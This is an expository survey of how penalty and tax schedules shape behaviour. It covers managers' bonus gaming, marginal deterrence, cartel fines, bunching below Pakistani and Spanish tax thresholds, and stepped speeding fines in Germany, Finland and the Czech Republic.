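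Once the hurdle is out of reach, the incentive reverses. The manager has no bonus to lose and gains by moving future expenses into the current year, which accountants call a "big bath". Jensen watched one manufacturer pull sales forward and then take a big bath in the same year. In September it announced a 10% price rise from 2 January, which encouraged customers to order early. In November, when it was clear that the managers would miss their bonus targets anyway, the company announced the largest quarterly loss in its history. Managers close to the upper cap also have a reason to push revenue into the next year, because further improvement this year would not raise their bonus.

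The threshold penalty creates the same incentive when an agent can shift violations between years without changing their total. An agent with a violation of 18 in each of two years pays 40. If it moves 8 units from the first year to the second, it has violations of 10 and 26 and pays 20. A convex penalty gives it a reason to even out its figures instead. An agent with violations of 8 and 28 pays 42.4, but reporting 18 in both years reduces the penalty to 32.4.

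Even without a hurdle or a cap, a manager gains from making results fluctuate if the bonus rises at an increasing rate. In Jensen's example, a manager who meets the target every year earns a bonus of $12,000. One who alternates between 80% and 120% of the target earns $10,000 and $20,000, an average of $15,000. The manager can gain even if the fluctuations lower total performance somewhat.

Jensen therefore recommends a straight line with no floor, jump or cap. Moving a sale from one year to another then changes the total bonus only by interest. A linear bonus that does not depend on the target also removes the motive to negotiate an easy target. In one case, a sales executive at a drinks company deliberately underestimated demand to beat the forecast, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

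Jensen acknowledges that under the recommendation a dishonest manager can still gain by inventing sales, since pay still rises with reported performance, and that only good controls and penalties for lying will prevent this. The linear penalty likewise leaves a motive to hide. The gain from reform is also uncertain. Jensen suggests productivity could rise by 50–100% where such schemes are in use, but he based the figure on a 1952 account of a single machine shop and knew of no good estimates for the wider economy.

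### Marginal deterrence

Suppose an agent gains 0.6 per unit and can commit a violation of any size up to 50. Under the linear penalty it commits none, because each unit adds 1 to the penalty. Under the convex penalty it stops at 6, where the marginal penalty reaches 0.6. Under the capped penalty it commits the full 50, for a gain of 30 and a penalty of 20.

If the same agent could go no further than 30, the cap would deter it completely, because the gain of 18 would be less than the penalty of 20. A cap can therefore produce good behaviour among agents with limited opportunities and the worst possible behaviour among those with larger ones. The threshold penalty has a similar effect, since an agent that can reach only 30 stops at 10, while one that can reach 50 goes to 50.

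Beccaria argued in the eighteenth century, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, that if two crimes of unequal harm carry equal punishments, nothing deters people from committing the worse one whenever they gain more from it. Bentham added examples in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If stealing ten shillings carries no more punishment than stealing five, the theft of the other five goes unpunished. If burglars face the same sentence for theft as for theft with murder, they have a motive to kill, because killing makes the theft easier and improves their chances of escape.

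Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* ranks the lawmaker's aims. The law should first try to prevent all offences. If someone will offend anyway, it should lead them to choose a less harmful offence, and then to do no more harm than their purpose requires. Bentham rejected the objection that passion does not calculate. He argued that everyone calculates to some extent, and that people driven by money do so most.

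Stigler brought the idea into modern economics to answer Becker's argument for very high fines. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000. Stigler argued that good enforcement requires the expected penalty to rise at least as fast as the offender's expected gain. Doubling or halving every penalty in a well-designed schedule can therefore distort the choice between small and large offences.

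Equal maximum fines can still provide marginal deterrence if the police pursue worse offences harder, as with kidnappers who kill. This defence of maximum fines works only if enforcers can look for each offence separately. A patrol or a general audit looks for many offences at once, so it gives them much the same chance of detection. Steven Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that penalties may then need to rise more steeply with harm than they would if each person could commit only one kind of offence. If enforcement is specific to each act, the best penalties for different acts are equal. Wilde's *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (1992) also identifies shared enforcement costs as a necessary condition when comparing penalties across crimes.

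### The cost of lighter penalties for lesser offences

If the penalty for the worst offence is already at its maximum, the authority can widen the gap only by lowering the penalty for lesser ones. That makes the lesser offences more attractive to people who would otherwise have obeyed.

Suppose two offences each carry a penalty of 20 that is certain to be imposed. One person would gain 22 from the lesser offence and 30 from the greater, and commits the greater for a net gain of 10. Another would gain 12 from the lesser and 15 from the greater, and commits neither. If the authority cuts the penalty for the lesser offence to 10, the first person switches to it for a net gain of 12, and the second now commits it for a net gain of 2. If the lesser offence does 15 of harm and the greater 60, each person who switches reduces harm by 45 and each new offender adds 15. The cut reduces total harm only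 if there are fewer than three new offenders for each person who switches.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, work out the best enforcement policy for an authority that monitors every level of an activity at the same rate. For less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and the law should permit some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may have to rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. The lower end of this schedule resembles the convex penalty, with its low slope for small violations, though the upper end need not.

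The balance can also depend on how many other people are offending. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, start from the fact that police forces and tax agencies cannot hire staff at short notice, so when many people offend at once, each is less likely to be investigated. Two very different levels of crime can then sustain themselves under the same law.

In their model, two people each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe one, and the authority can investigate only the person who looks more suspicious. Suppose the moderate crime is worth 7 and the severe one 14, and both carry a penalty of 20. If one person obeys, the other faces a 70% chance of investigation for the moderate crime and 90% for the severe one. The expected penalties are 14 and 18, each more than the crime is worth. If both commit the severe crime, each faces a 50% chance of investigation and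 an expected penalty of 10, which leaves a net gain of 4. Switching to the moderate crime would cut a person's chance of investigation to 30% but reduce the net gain to 1.

Now suppose the authority lowers the penalty for the moderate crime to 8. If both people would have committed the severe crime, each can now gain 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 by switching to the moderate one, which is more than the 4 from the severe crime, so the crime wave ends. But someone whose neighbour obeys the law can now gain 7 − 5.6 = 1.4 from the moderate crime, so universal obedience ends too. With these numbers, both people end up committing the moderate crime in either case. Bond and Hagerty prove that when a crime wave would otherwise occur, some reduction in the lesser penalty always does more good than harm. When people would otherwise obey, the reduction often does more harm than good.

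### Cartel fines

*Analysis of Current Penalty Schemes for Violations of Antitrust Laws* (Motchenkova and Kort, 2006) compares how two penalty schedules affect price-fixing, an offence that continues for years. One is a fixed fine, and the other is a fine proportional to the gains a firm has accumulated from the cartel. At the time, most countries capped cartel fines at a set sum or at 10% of a firm's annual turnover. The fixed fine represents the penalty for cartels so serious that their fines always reach the cap.

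At each moment, the firm in the model chooses a price from the competitive level up to the monopoly level. A higher price brings more profit but a greater chance of a fine. Experience makes the firm better at collusion, so early price-fixing also raises later profits.

Motchenkova and Kort work through an example with ten periods and a monopoly profit of 2 per period. A firm charging the full monopoly price would have a 50% chance of a fine. If the fine is 2, the firm starts with 96% of the monopoly markup and still charges 75% of it at the end. If the fine is 20, it starts at 58% and stops fixing prices after seven periods. The fine would have to be 48, or 24 times the monopoly profit for one period, to prevent price-fixing from the start, which Motchenkova and Kort conclude would bankrupt the firm immediately.

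A fine proportional to accumulated gains starts small and grows as a firm keeps colluding. After ten years, a firm that continues risks a fine based on ten years' gains in return for one more year of profit. In the model, only a firm that is still fixing prices can be caught, so stopping protects everything it has already gained. The firm gradually lowers its price and eventually stops colluding, even if the fine is moderate. It stops sooner if the fine rate or the chance of detection is higher.

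This result is weaker than full deterrence, because the firm profits from the cartel for years and keeps the money. It also holds only if the benefit of experience is small compared with the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, and the numerical example for the proportional fine does not meet that condition. If the law caps the proportional fine, the incentive to stop no longer grows once the fine reaches the cap.

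Motchenkova and Kort also conclude that when fines are already high, raising the chance of detection works better than raising fines further. That conclusion depends on comparing equal absolute increases. In their formula, the firm's eventual total gain is inversely proportional to the fine rate multiplied by the detection rate, so doubling either rate halves the gain. Raising the detection rate from 0.2 to 0.3 has more effect than raising the fine rate from 2 to 2.1 because the first is a 50% increase and the second is only 5%. Which policy is better therefore depends on what each increase costs the authority.

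## Tax records: bunching below thresholds

Many income taxes contain kinks and notches, and tax authorities record exactly what each person reports. People near a threshold can stop below it or cross it and pay more tax. This resembles the choice a penalty schedule creates, although moving into a higher tax bracket is not a violation. Tax records can show how many people stop below the threshold, and sometimes whether they changed what they did or only what they reported.

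### How the method works

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used bunching to measure responses to kinks. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) developed a version for notches. Researchers compare the incomes people report with an estimate of what they would have reported without the kink or notch. The same comparison works for other recorded quantities, such as driving speeds.

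Pakistan's income tax had a notch at 500,000 rupees a year, where the rate on a self-employed person's whole income rose by 2.5 percentage points. One more rupee of income therefore added 12,500 rupees of tax. Suppose the rate was 10% for incomes up to 500,000 and 12.5% for higher incomes. Someone who earned 500,000 kept 450,000, while someone who earned 510,000 kept only 446,250. Take-home pay did not return to 450,000 until income reached about 514,300. Anyone who earned between 500,000 and that amount could have worked less and kept more. Economists call such a range strictly dominated, because nobody who understood the tax and could freely adjust their income would choose to be in it.

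To measure the response, a researcher counts the taxpayers in each narrow income band. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts on both sides of the threshold, leaving out the bands near it, and extends the curve across the gap. The curve estimates how many people each band would contain without the notch.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 people in every band of 1,000 rupees, but the records show 800 more people than predicted at or just below 500,000 rupees and only 60 in each band between 500,000 and 520,000. Each of those 20 bands is missing 40 people, so the total missing is 800, the same as the number of extra people at or just below the threshold. Kleven and Waseem find where the gap ends by moving its upper edge until these two numbers match.

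In the example, the gap ends at 520,000. A person who would have earned that much without the notch is the marginal buncher, who is indifferent between coming down to 500,000 and staying above it. People who would have earned a little less prefer to come down, and people who would have earned more prefer to stay above it.

The 60 people left in each dominated band may have stayed because their working hours are fixed or because they don't know about the notch. Economists call such obstacles frictions. If frictions hold back 60% of people, the 800 who moved are only 40% of those who would like to, so 2,000 people would bunch without frictions. At 100 people per band, they would come from 20 bands, which again puts the marginal buncher at 520,000.

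The last step converts this distance into an elasticity, the percentage by which income changes when people keep 1% more of each extra rupee. Waseem (2013), in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the Pakistani study, gives a shortcut formula:

e ≈ (Δz/z)² ÷ (Δt/(1 − t))

Here z is the income at the notch, Δz is the distance the marginal buncher moves, t is the tax rate below the notch and Δt is the jump in the rate. The example gives 0.04² ÷ (0.025/0.9), or about 0.06, which is an upper bound. A taxpayer who kept 10% more of each extra rupee would therefore raise their income by at most about 0.6%.

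People who respond weakly to ordinary tax changes can still bunch heavily at a notch. For example, increasing income from 500,000 to 520,000 raises the tax bill from 50,000 to 65,000, which takes 75% of the additional income.

### Weak responses to kinks

A kink gives people much less reason than a notch to lower their income to the threshold. If the rate rose from 10% to 12.5% only on income above 500,000, someone earning 510,000 would pay an extra 250 rupees, compared with 12,750 under the notch. A kink also has no dominated range, so when few people bunch there, researchers cannot tell whether people are insensitive to tax or held back by frictions.

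Saez looked for bunching at the kinks in the US income tax and found it only at the income where people start to owe tax and at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. Only self-employed people bunched at the credit's first kink, where the subsidy stops growing with earnings. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, but self-employed people largely choose what to declare. Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern.

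### The Pakistani notches

Kleven and Waseem used all the personal income tax returns filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million. The rate for self-employed people rose from 0 to 25% over thirteen notches, and wage earners had a separate schedule with lower rates and smaller jumps.

Rounding made it harder to count the people who bunched because of a notch. About 60% of self-employed people reported incomes in whole thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers, so some people would have reported exactly 500,000 even without a notch there. Kleven and Waseem first analysed only the people who did not round. They then analysed everyone, using the clusters at round numbers without a notch to estimate how much rounding to expect at the notches.

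Self-employed people bunched below every notch examined. At four of the higher notches, the excess among people who did not round was 1.7 to 5.5 times the distribution's estimated height without the notch. Wage earners also bunched, but their excess was only 0.3 to 0.8 times that height.

Many people nevertheless stayed in the dominated ranges. Waseem reports that, of the people expected there without a notch, 51–86% of the self-employed and up to 90% of wage earners had not moved. Without frictions, bunching would be two to seven times as large among the self-employed and about ten times as large among wage earners.

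Misunderstanding partly explains why people were in the dominated ranges. Around 15–30% of them had filed returns on which the tax they calculated did not match their stated income, compared with around 5–10% of those just below the notches. Individuals also learned or adjusted, and almost everyone in a dominated range had left it within three years. Others took their place, although the total share of people in these ranges fell somewhat over the period.

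In the earlier example of a threshold penalty at 10, no agent had a reason to choose a violation between 10 and 30. The Pakistani records suggest that many people in real populations will fall in such a range, particularly soon after a threshold appears or when they are new to it. The gap above a threshold is therefore a poor measure of the incentive's strength.

Corrected for frictions, the response of self-employed people was about 5–15% of their income. The underlying elasticities were mostly between 0.05 and 0.25 for the self-employed and generally 0.05 or lower for wage earners. Large bunching at a notch is therefore weak evidence that people would respond strongly to a gradual increase in tax.

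Pakistan also had a notch based on the type of income. Anyone who got at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rate on all their income, which raised the rate by six percentage points on average for those with mixed incomes. Many people reported self-employment shares below 50%, often well below. Others clustered at exactly 50%, where the higher rate applied. They may simply have split their income evenly on the form, or they may have believed that 50% still qualified for the lower rate, since at the other notches income exactly at the threshold was taxed at the lower rate.

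### Real change and concealment

To tell whether people clustered at a notch earned less or only reported less, researchers need a second source of information or a setting where only one of those responses makes sense.

For Pakistani wage earners, the second source was employers' wage reports. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012), an earlier draft of the study, compared bunching in these reports with bunching in taxable income. An employee cannot easily falsify an employer's report, so bunching in reported wages probably reflects a real change in pay or hours. This bunching accounted for about two-thirds of wage earners' total response. The same check is not possible for self-employed people, who have no employer to report their income.

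*Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) studies a setting in which real changes could explain very little of the bunching. Most Pakistani companies in the study paid the larger of 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover in tax. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. Above that point, every 100 rupees of invented costs saves 35 rupees of tax, but below it invented costs save nothing because the tax no longer depends on profit. A company that overstates its costs therefore has a reason to stop when its reported profit falls to 1.43% of turnover.

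Many companies reported profits almost exactly at the kink. The minimum tax did not apply in 2008, and the bunching vanished that year. In 2010 the tax rate on turnover doubled, which moved the kink to 2.86%, and companies bunched there instead. The kink barely changed the incentive to produce. Waseem reports that changes in output alone could explain the bunching only if the elasticity of output were about 133, far beyond any plausible value. Best and colleagues estimate that the switch from taxing profit to taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

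This is close to a direct test of the earlier model of hiding part of a violation, in which an agent understates its figure only as long as each hidden unit lowers the bill. The companies likewise stopped understating profit at the point where the tax on it became flat.

### Spanish firms and the €6 million line

In Spain, the chance of detection jumped at €6 million in annual revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied the special tax unit that monitors firms above this threshold. The unit had more auditors per firm, and they were more experienced. Taxes, reporting rules and statutory penalties were the same on both sides of the threshold, so only the expected penalty had a notch.

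Spanish firms bunched just below €6 million in reported revenue in every year from 1995 to 2007. In the working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) estimate that firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average. That average includes firms that did not respond, and those that did reduced theirs by €276,000 to €520,000. Spain also taxed small companies at a rate five percentage points lower, but no bunching appeared at the revenue limits for that lower rate.

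The response was also larger where auditors had more records to compare. A business customer records its purchases to claim tax credits, so auditors can compare its records with the seller's. Sales to the public leave fewer records. In several industries that sell mainly to other businesses, the average reduction was €110,000–150,000, compared with €60,000–70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels.

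To separate under-reporting from lower output, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at firms' spending on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue. A firm that sells €6.4 million of goods and spends €3.2 million on materials has a materials share of 50%. If it reports only €6 million in revenue, that share appears to be 53%. If it instead cuts its sales to €6 million, it also buys fewer materials, so the share need not rise.

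In the model, firms that actually produce less to stay below the threshold are more productive than firms with similar revenue, and need less labour and materials for each euro of revenue. Wages and materials should therefore both be a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it. The wage share was lower below the threshold, but the materials share was sharply higher, so lower output alone cannot explain the pattern.

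Hidden revenue alone does not explain the data either, because it would raise both shares below the threshold. The combination makes sense if firms also overstated their materials, which reduces corporate tax and value-added tax (VAT), and understated their wages, which reduces payroll tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez caution that these patterns do not identify causal effects. The patterns rule out a purely real response, but some firms may still have limited their sales or split into several companies.

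According to *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), Garbinti and colleagues found in 2023 that French wealth-tax payers bunched sharply at thresholds that changed how much information they had to provide, but not at thresholds where only the tax rate changed. Together with the Spanish results, this suggests that people who conceal income or wealth may care more about scrutiny than about a modest change in the rate.

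In an article for the University of Warwick, Almunia proposes replacing Spain's threshold with enforcement that increases with a firm's size and complexity. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) points instead to having the tax authority verify the figures that determine which enforcement regime a firm faces. In its theoretical model, this verification leaves firms no reason to misreport their size, but reported profits still bunch at the levels that let firms avoid an audit.

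### VAT registration

A VAT registration threshold changes both the tax and the chance of detection, because a registered firm's invoices create records that tax authorities can check against those of its customers and suppliers. Waseem's thesis uses the Pakistani threshold to measure how much these records reduce evasion.

In June 2010 Pakistan announced a 25% flat tax on partnerships and backdated it to the tax year that was about to end. Most of the year's business was already complete, so firms could do little to change their real earnings, but they could still change what they reported. The taxable earnings of partnerships that continued to report income fell by more than 50% relative to those of sole proprietors, whose tax had not changed that year. About 55% of the owners of partnerships that disappeared from the tax records later reported income as sole proprietors, so part of the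 response was a change of tax category.

Waseem then compared the responses of partnerships just above and just below the VAT threshold. Evasion changed abruptly at the threshold, and Waseem concludes that VAT registration made firms more compliant. The comparison assumes that firms on the two sides are otherwise similar, which would be false if the firms most determined to evade tax deliberately stayed below the threshold.

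Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite a 2009 study by Onji, which found that some Japanese firms presented themselves as several smaller firms to avoid compulsory VAT registration.

### Fuel-economy ratings

Carmakers can respond to a notch by changing the product. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) examined the US Gas Guzzler Tax and the fuel-economy labels that cars must carry. A car gets a lower tax or a better label once its rating passes certain decimal points. Carmakers adjusted their cars' ratings to land just on the favourable side of these points.

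A rating comes from a laboratory test, so raising it generally requires a physical change to the car, but that change can be very small. A car rated at 20.4 miles per gallon needs only another tenth of a mile per gallon, an improvement of about 0.5%, to qualify for a lower tax. A real change may therefore serve the law's purpose little better than a false report would.

### The dispute over measuring responsiveness

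Bunching shows that some people respond, but measuring how strongly they respond is much harder. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) explain in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that the elasticity of taxable income determines the tax rate that raises the most revenue, so a method that misestimates the elasticity can mislead policymakers.

In 2021, Blomquist, Newey and co-authors raised the main objection, that the number of extra people at a kink is not enough to determine how far they moved. The excess is roughly the number of people who would have been in each band above the kink, multiplied by the number of bands moved by the person who moved furthest. If there are 800 extra people and each band of 1,000 rupees would have contained 100, that person moved 8,000 rupees. If each band would have contained 200 people, the distance was 4,000 rupees, and if it would have contained 50, the distance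 was 16,000. These people have already moved, so the records don't show how many each band would have contained. Researchers estimate this by fitting a smooth curve to the data on either side, but many different smooth curves fit that data.

*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) accepts the objection but argues that bunching is still compelling evidence of some response if incomes would have been smoothly distributed without the jump. It replaces the single estimate with a range based on weaker assumptions. Researchers can also look at incomes in a year or place without the jump, instead of guessing the missing part of the curve. The disappearance of the Pakistani companies' bunching in 2008 is evidence of this kind.

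*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows how to test whether an elasticity estimate holds under different assumptions. For self-employed people at the Earned Income Tax Credit kink, the estimate held among the unmarried but depended on the assumptions among the married. Moore uses the bunching itself, rather than an elasticity, to predict how changes to tax brackets would affect revenue.

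Notches also let researchers estimate how common frictions are from the people who remain in the dominated range. Kleven and Waseem still have to assume that frictions are equally common just above that range, where some people may stay simply because they prefer the higher income. They therefore report lower and upper bounds for the elasticity.

The estimates also depend on how uncertain the missing part of the curve is. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) studies this problem with simulated data, which cannot show whether real tax records are as smooth as the method requires.

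The Pakistani and Spanish records show that a jump leads people to stop just below it, and this finding doesn't depend on an elasticity. The dispute matters much more for anyone who wants to use bunching at one threshold to predict the effect of a different schedule.

### Behaviour away from the line

Bunching studies are also poorly suited to measuring concealment far from a threshold. They estimate the smooth curve from people further away, so if everyone hides the same share of income, the curve already includes the hiding and no excess appears.

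In the Spanish accounts, firms below the €6 million revenue threshold reported average taxable profits of about 5% of revenue, compared with 6% for firms above it. The difference persisted well beyond the range where firms bunched, so small firms with no prospect of reaching €6 million may also have been hiding profits.

The richest taxpayers can be just as far from any threshold. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* cites a 2024 study of Colombia's wealth tax by Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, which found clear bunching at the tax brackets and also found that two-fifths of the wealthiest 0.01% hid a third of their wealth offshore. Counting the people just below a bracket would miss most of that hidden wealth.

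Comparing schedules of different shapes requires a change in the schedule, such as Pakistan's in 2008, which gave wage earners the option of a schedule with kinks instead of notches. For those who chose whichever tax was lower, two kinks at different incomes replaced each notch. Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching and gaps at the old notches disappeared. At the new kinks where the marginal rate rose, any bunching was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the jumps in tax removed the incentive to stop just below them, but the bunching results alone do not show whether wage earners as a whole reported more of their income afterwards.

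## Speeding fines and drug sentences that rise in steps

Many countries set speeding fines in steps, so the schedule is a series of threshold penalties. A driver who crosses a step pays more only if a camera or a police officer catches them, unlike a taxpayer who reports an income above a notch. If drivers are caught on one trip in a hundred, a jump of €60 raises the expected fine per trip by only 60 cents.

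### German drivers and the 2009 increase

*Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) analysed 154,970 speeding tickets from mobile cameras on German motorways with a limit of 100 km/h. The tickets date from 2005–2006 and from January 2009 to March 2010. In February 2009 Germany raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit but not the lower ones, so the jump in the fine at that threshold grew from €33.50 to €63.50. The last column of the table combines both periods and shows where tickets bunched just below the next step.

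| Speed over the limit | Fine before | Fine after | Extra tickets just below the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 km/h | €30 | €30 | Unclear |
| 21–25 km/h | €63.50 | €93.50 | 36% |
| 26–30 km/h | €73.50 | €103.50 | 42% |
| 31–40 km/h | €98.50 | €143.50 | None |
| 41–50 km/h | €123.50 | €183.50 | None |
| 51–60 km/h | €173.50 | €263.50 | None |

Some steps also bring penalty points, and drivers more than 40 km/h over the limit lose their licence for at least a month. A slightly higher fine may matter little to someone already risking a ban.

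The percentages compare the extra tickets with the number expected at a single whole-number speed in km/h. At the 25 km/h line, the extra tickets were spread over two speeds, so each speed had only about 18% more tickets than expected. No gap was visible above any of the lines.

Traxler and colleagues also examined about 290,000 readings from single-lane roads, taken by traffic monitors that record law-abiding drivers as well as speeders. They found an excess of 17% just below the 15 km/h line, but none at the speed limit or at any line from 20 km/h upwards. The bunching at 25 and 30 km/h therefore appeared only in the motorway tickets. The monitors averaged each car's speed over a stretch of road and also recorded cars in heavy traffic, which may have blurred any bunching.

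Ignorance of the steps does not seem to be the main reason for the weak response. In a 2013 survey of about 1,000 drivers, the typical estimate of the fine rose at most of the steps, and about half correctly identified each threshold when asked directly. Nearly three-quarters admitted speeding, and 85% of those said they would aim for a speed just below a threshold.

Hitting that speed is harder. European rules let a speedometer show up to 13% more than the true speed, and only about a third of respondents knew how much the police deduct from a camera reading before setting the fine. Drivers who think cameras are rare also have little reason to aim for a threshold.

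After the 2009 increase, the share of vehicles travelling more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0% to 2.3%. Among tickets close to that threshold, the proportion at or just below it rose by about five percentage points. Much of the response may therefore have come from people who slowed down more than they needed to get under a threshold, and a count of drivers bunched just below one would miss them.

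This comparison over time has no group of drivers whose fines stayed the same, so other changes may have contributed. The reform also raised every fine above the line by at least €30, so the effect of a larger jump cannot be separated from that of higher fines in general. In the 2013 survey, drivers' estimates were still closer to the old fines than to the new ones.

### Finnish fines that depend on income

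Finland has a much larger jump for many drivers. Anyone 7–20 km/h over the limit pays a fixed fine of €140–200. Above 20 km/h over, the fine is a number of "day-fines", usually 10 to 12 for drivers just past that threshold. Each day-fine is one-sixtieth of the driver's monthly net income above €255, minus €3 for each dependant.

Ten day-fines come to about €635 for someone with a net income of €4,062 a month and no dependants. For someone with €1,105 a month they would come to €142, so that driver pays the legal minimum of €200 instead, and crossing the threshold for day-fines adds nothing to the fine. Day-fines have no maximum amount, and in 2019 the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received a fine of €120,680.

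Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no bunching just below the speed at which fines become income-based. Traffic monitors showed speeds clustering around the speed limits instead. Camera tickets showed no bunching at the threshold either, even among the quarter of drivers with the highest incomes, whose fines rose there by about €500.

Drivers did not avoid the line, so those ticketed just above it were similar to those ticketed just below it, apart from the fine. This let Kaila measure how a larger fine affects later behaviour. Drivers just above the line paid about €200 more on average and were 15% less likely to commit another traffic offence within six months, a drop of about two percentage points from 13.7%.

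The fall was 4.5 percentage points in the top income quarter. In the bottom quarter, where the fine rose by only about €50, there was no measurable change. After a year, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant.

Drivers therefore reacted to the jump only after they had paid the larger fine. Kaila concludes that they misunderstood the schedule at least in part. If they had known the schedule but found it too much effort to watch their speed closely enough to stay just below the jump, they would have learned nothing new from a large fine, and it should not have changed their behaviour.

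In Kaila's model, drivers treat the stepped schedule as a straight line, which economists call ironing. Suppose a driver believes the fine is €8 for each km/h over the limit. At 25 km/h over, the driver expects to pay €200 but is fined €600, or €24 per km/h. If the driver gives equal weight to the old belief and the new evidence, the estimate rises to €16 per km/h, and the driver slows down.

This explains why drivers don't bunch, because a linear penalty gives no reason to stop at one particular speed. It may also explain why the effect fades, since a driver who has slowed down receives smaller fines, lowers the estimate again and eventually speeds up.

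One of Kaila's results does not fit the model well. Drivers who had received other tickets in the previous four years should have had less to learn, but they reacted about three times as strongly as first-time offenders. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. Even if drivers do learn, they may also have difficulty controlling their speed. Drivers who reoffended after an income-based fine still did not bunch below the line, which could mean that they had not learned where it was or that they could not keep their speed just below it.

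Kaila attributes the difference from Germany to the German schedule being stable and the same for everyone. This explanation is plausible, but even in Germany the bunching was small and appeared at only some of the steps.

### A threshold that the police kept secret

In *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020), Dušek and Traxler used speed cameras to follow more than a million cars through Ricany, a Czech town near Prague. The cameras recorded 26 million trips between 2014 and 2018, including those below the speed limit. Police sent tickets only to cars at least 14 km/h over the limit, but they never announced this threshold. A second threshold, which was public, raised the fine from about $40 to $85 at a camera reading of 23 km/h over the limit.

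Cars did not bunch below either threshold. No bunching developed over the years, even among local cars that passed the cameras often. The cameras measured average speed over several hundred metres, so even a driver who knew where a threshold was would have found it hard to aim for.

Dušek and Traxler then compared cars whose top speeds were just above and just below each threshold. Receiving a ticket reduced a car's share of trips over the speed limit by about a third and its rate of further ticketable offences by 70%. The effect lasted at least two years.

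The higher fine had no statistically clear additional effect on average. This does not contradict the Finnish results, because the extra $45 was much smaller than the average Finnish increase, and the comparison covered only about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the lower threshold.

After receiving a ticket, most drivers in Ricany slowed to just below the speed limit. Trips at 7–14 km/h over the limit, which never led to a ticket, fell about as sharply as trips at 14–21 km/h over. A driver could instead conclude from a ticket that only speeds close to the recorded one are risky. That driver would slow down a little at a time and might eventually settle just below the ticketing threshold.

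Dušek and Traxler call this coarse learning, because one ticket makes the driver expect a penalty at any speed above the limit. The driver then stops trying speeds near the threshold and never finds out where it is. Reoffenders were an exception, slowing only modestly after their first ticket and more after their second.

Dušek and Traxler argue that authorities may do better by keeping secret the speed at which they start issuing fines. If the police announced that they ignored anything less than 14 km/h over the limit, a driver who cared only about fines could drive 13 km/h over without penalty.

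### The case for simple steps

The harm from speeding rises gradually with speed, so a smooth penalty could match the extra harm from each additional km/h. Steps cannot do this, because a driver in the middle of a band saves nothing by slowing down slightly. But Traxler and colleagues argue that steps may work better if drivers understand them and would ignore a more complicated schedule.

Their calculation covers motorway drivers with camera readings of at least 128 km/h. They infer from the amount of bunching that about 34% of these drivers respond to the stepped fines and 66% drive as though there were none. Under a smooth schedule, drivers who still paid attention to the fines would choose a better speed, but any who stopped paying attention would go back to the speed they would drive without fines.

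In the model's units, the benefit of the smooth schedule is 85 times the share of drivers who pay attention to it, and the loss is 157 times the share, g, who stop paying attention because of the change. The two are equal when 85 × (0.34 − g) = 157 × g, which gives a g of about 0.12. The smooth schedule is therefore better only if no more than about 12% of these drivers stop paying attention, which is more than a third of the 34% who responded to the steps.

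Traxler and colleagues describe the result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they did not measure how many drivers would stop paying attention. They also assume that every driver who does not bunch ignores the fines, which probably understates how many respond. If everyone paid attention to the steps, the limit would be 35% instead of 12%.

The argument is strongest against a complicated schedule. A fully accurate penalty would vary with the weather, the traffic and other conditions, and few drivers could keep track of it. But a linear fine of, say, €5 for each km/h over the limit would be easier to remember than the ten bands of the German schedule. If Kaila is right that drivers already think of stepped fines as a straight line, a linear fine would also match what they expect.

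The Finnish results show that drivers do not always understand the steps well. A jump of the same size for everyone might be easier to learn, but it would shift the burden towards poorer drivers. Kaila estimates that a fixed jump of €215 would reduce reoffending as much as the present system does. Drivers in the bottom income quarter would then pay about 41% of a month's net income for an offence just above the threshold, compared with 25% now. In the top quarter, the share would fall from 15% to 9%.

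### Officials who move cases across a line

The German, Finnish and Czech tickets came from automatic cameras. When an official decides what to record, bunching may reflect the official's choices rather than the offender's.

In Florida, the fine for speeding was $125 at 6–9 miles per hour over the limit and at least $200 from 10 miles per hour over, according to Quartz's *New research shows racial bias is often about who the police go easy on*. Of nearly one million tickets that the Florida Highway Patrol issued between 2005 and 2015, more than 30% were for exactly 9 miles per hour over.

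UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing* explains that officers can choose what speed to charge. They often write down a speed just below the jump to spare the driver the higher fine. Drivers who kept their speed just below the threshold would produce the same pattern. The result is similar to concealment, but the officer, who is the monitor, reduces the figure, and the driver does not have to hide anything.

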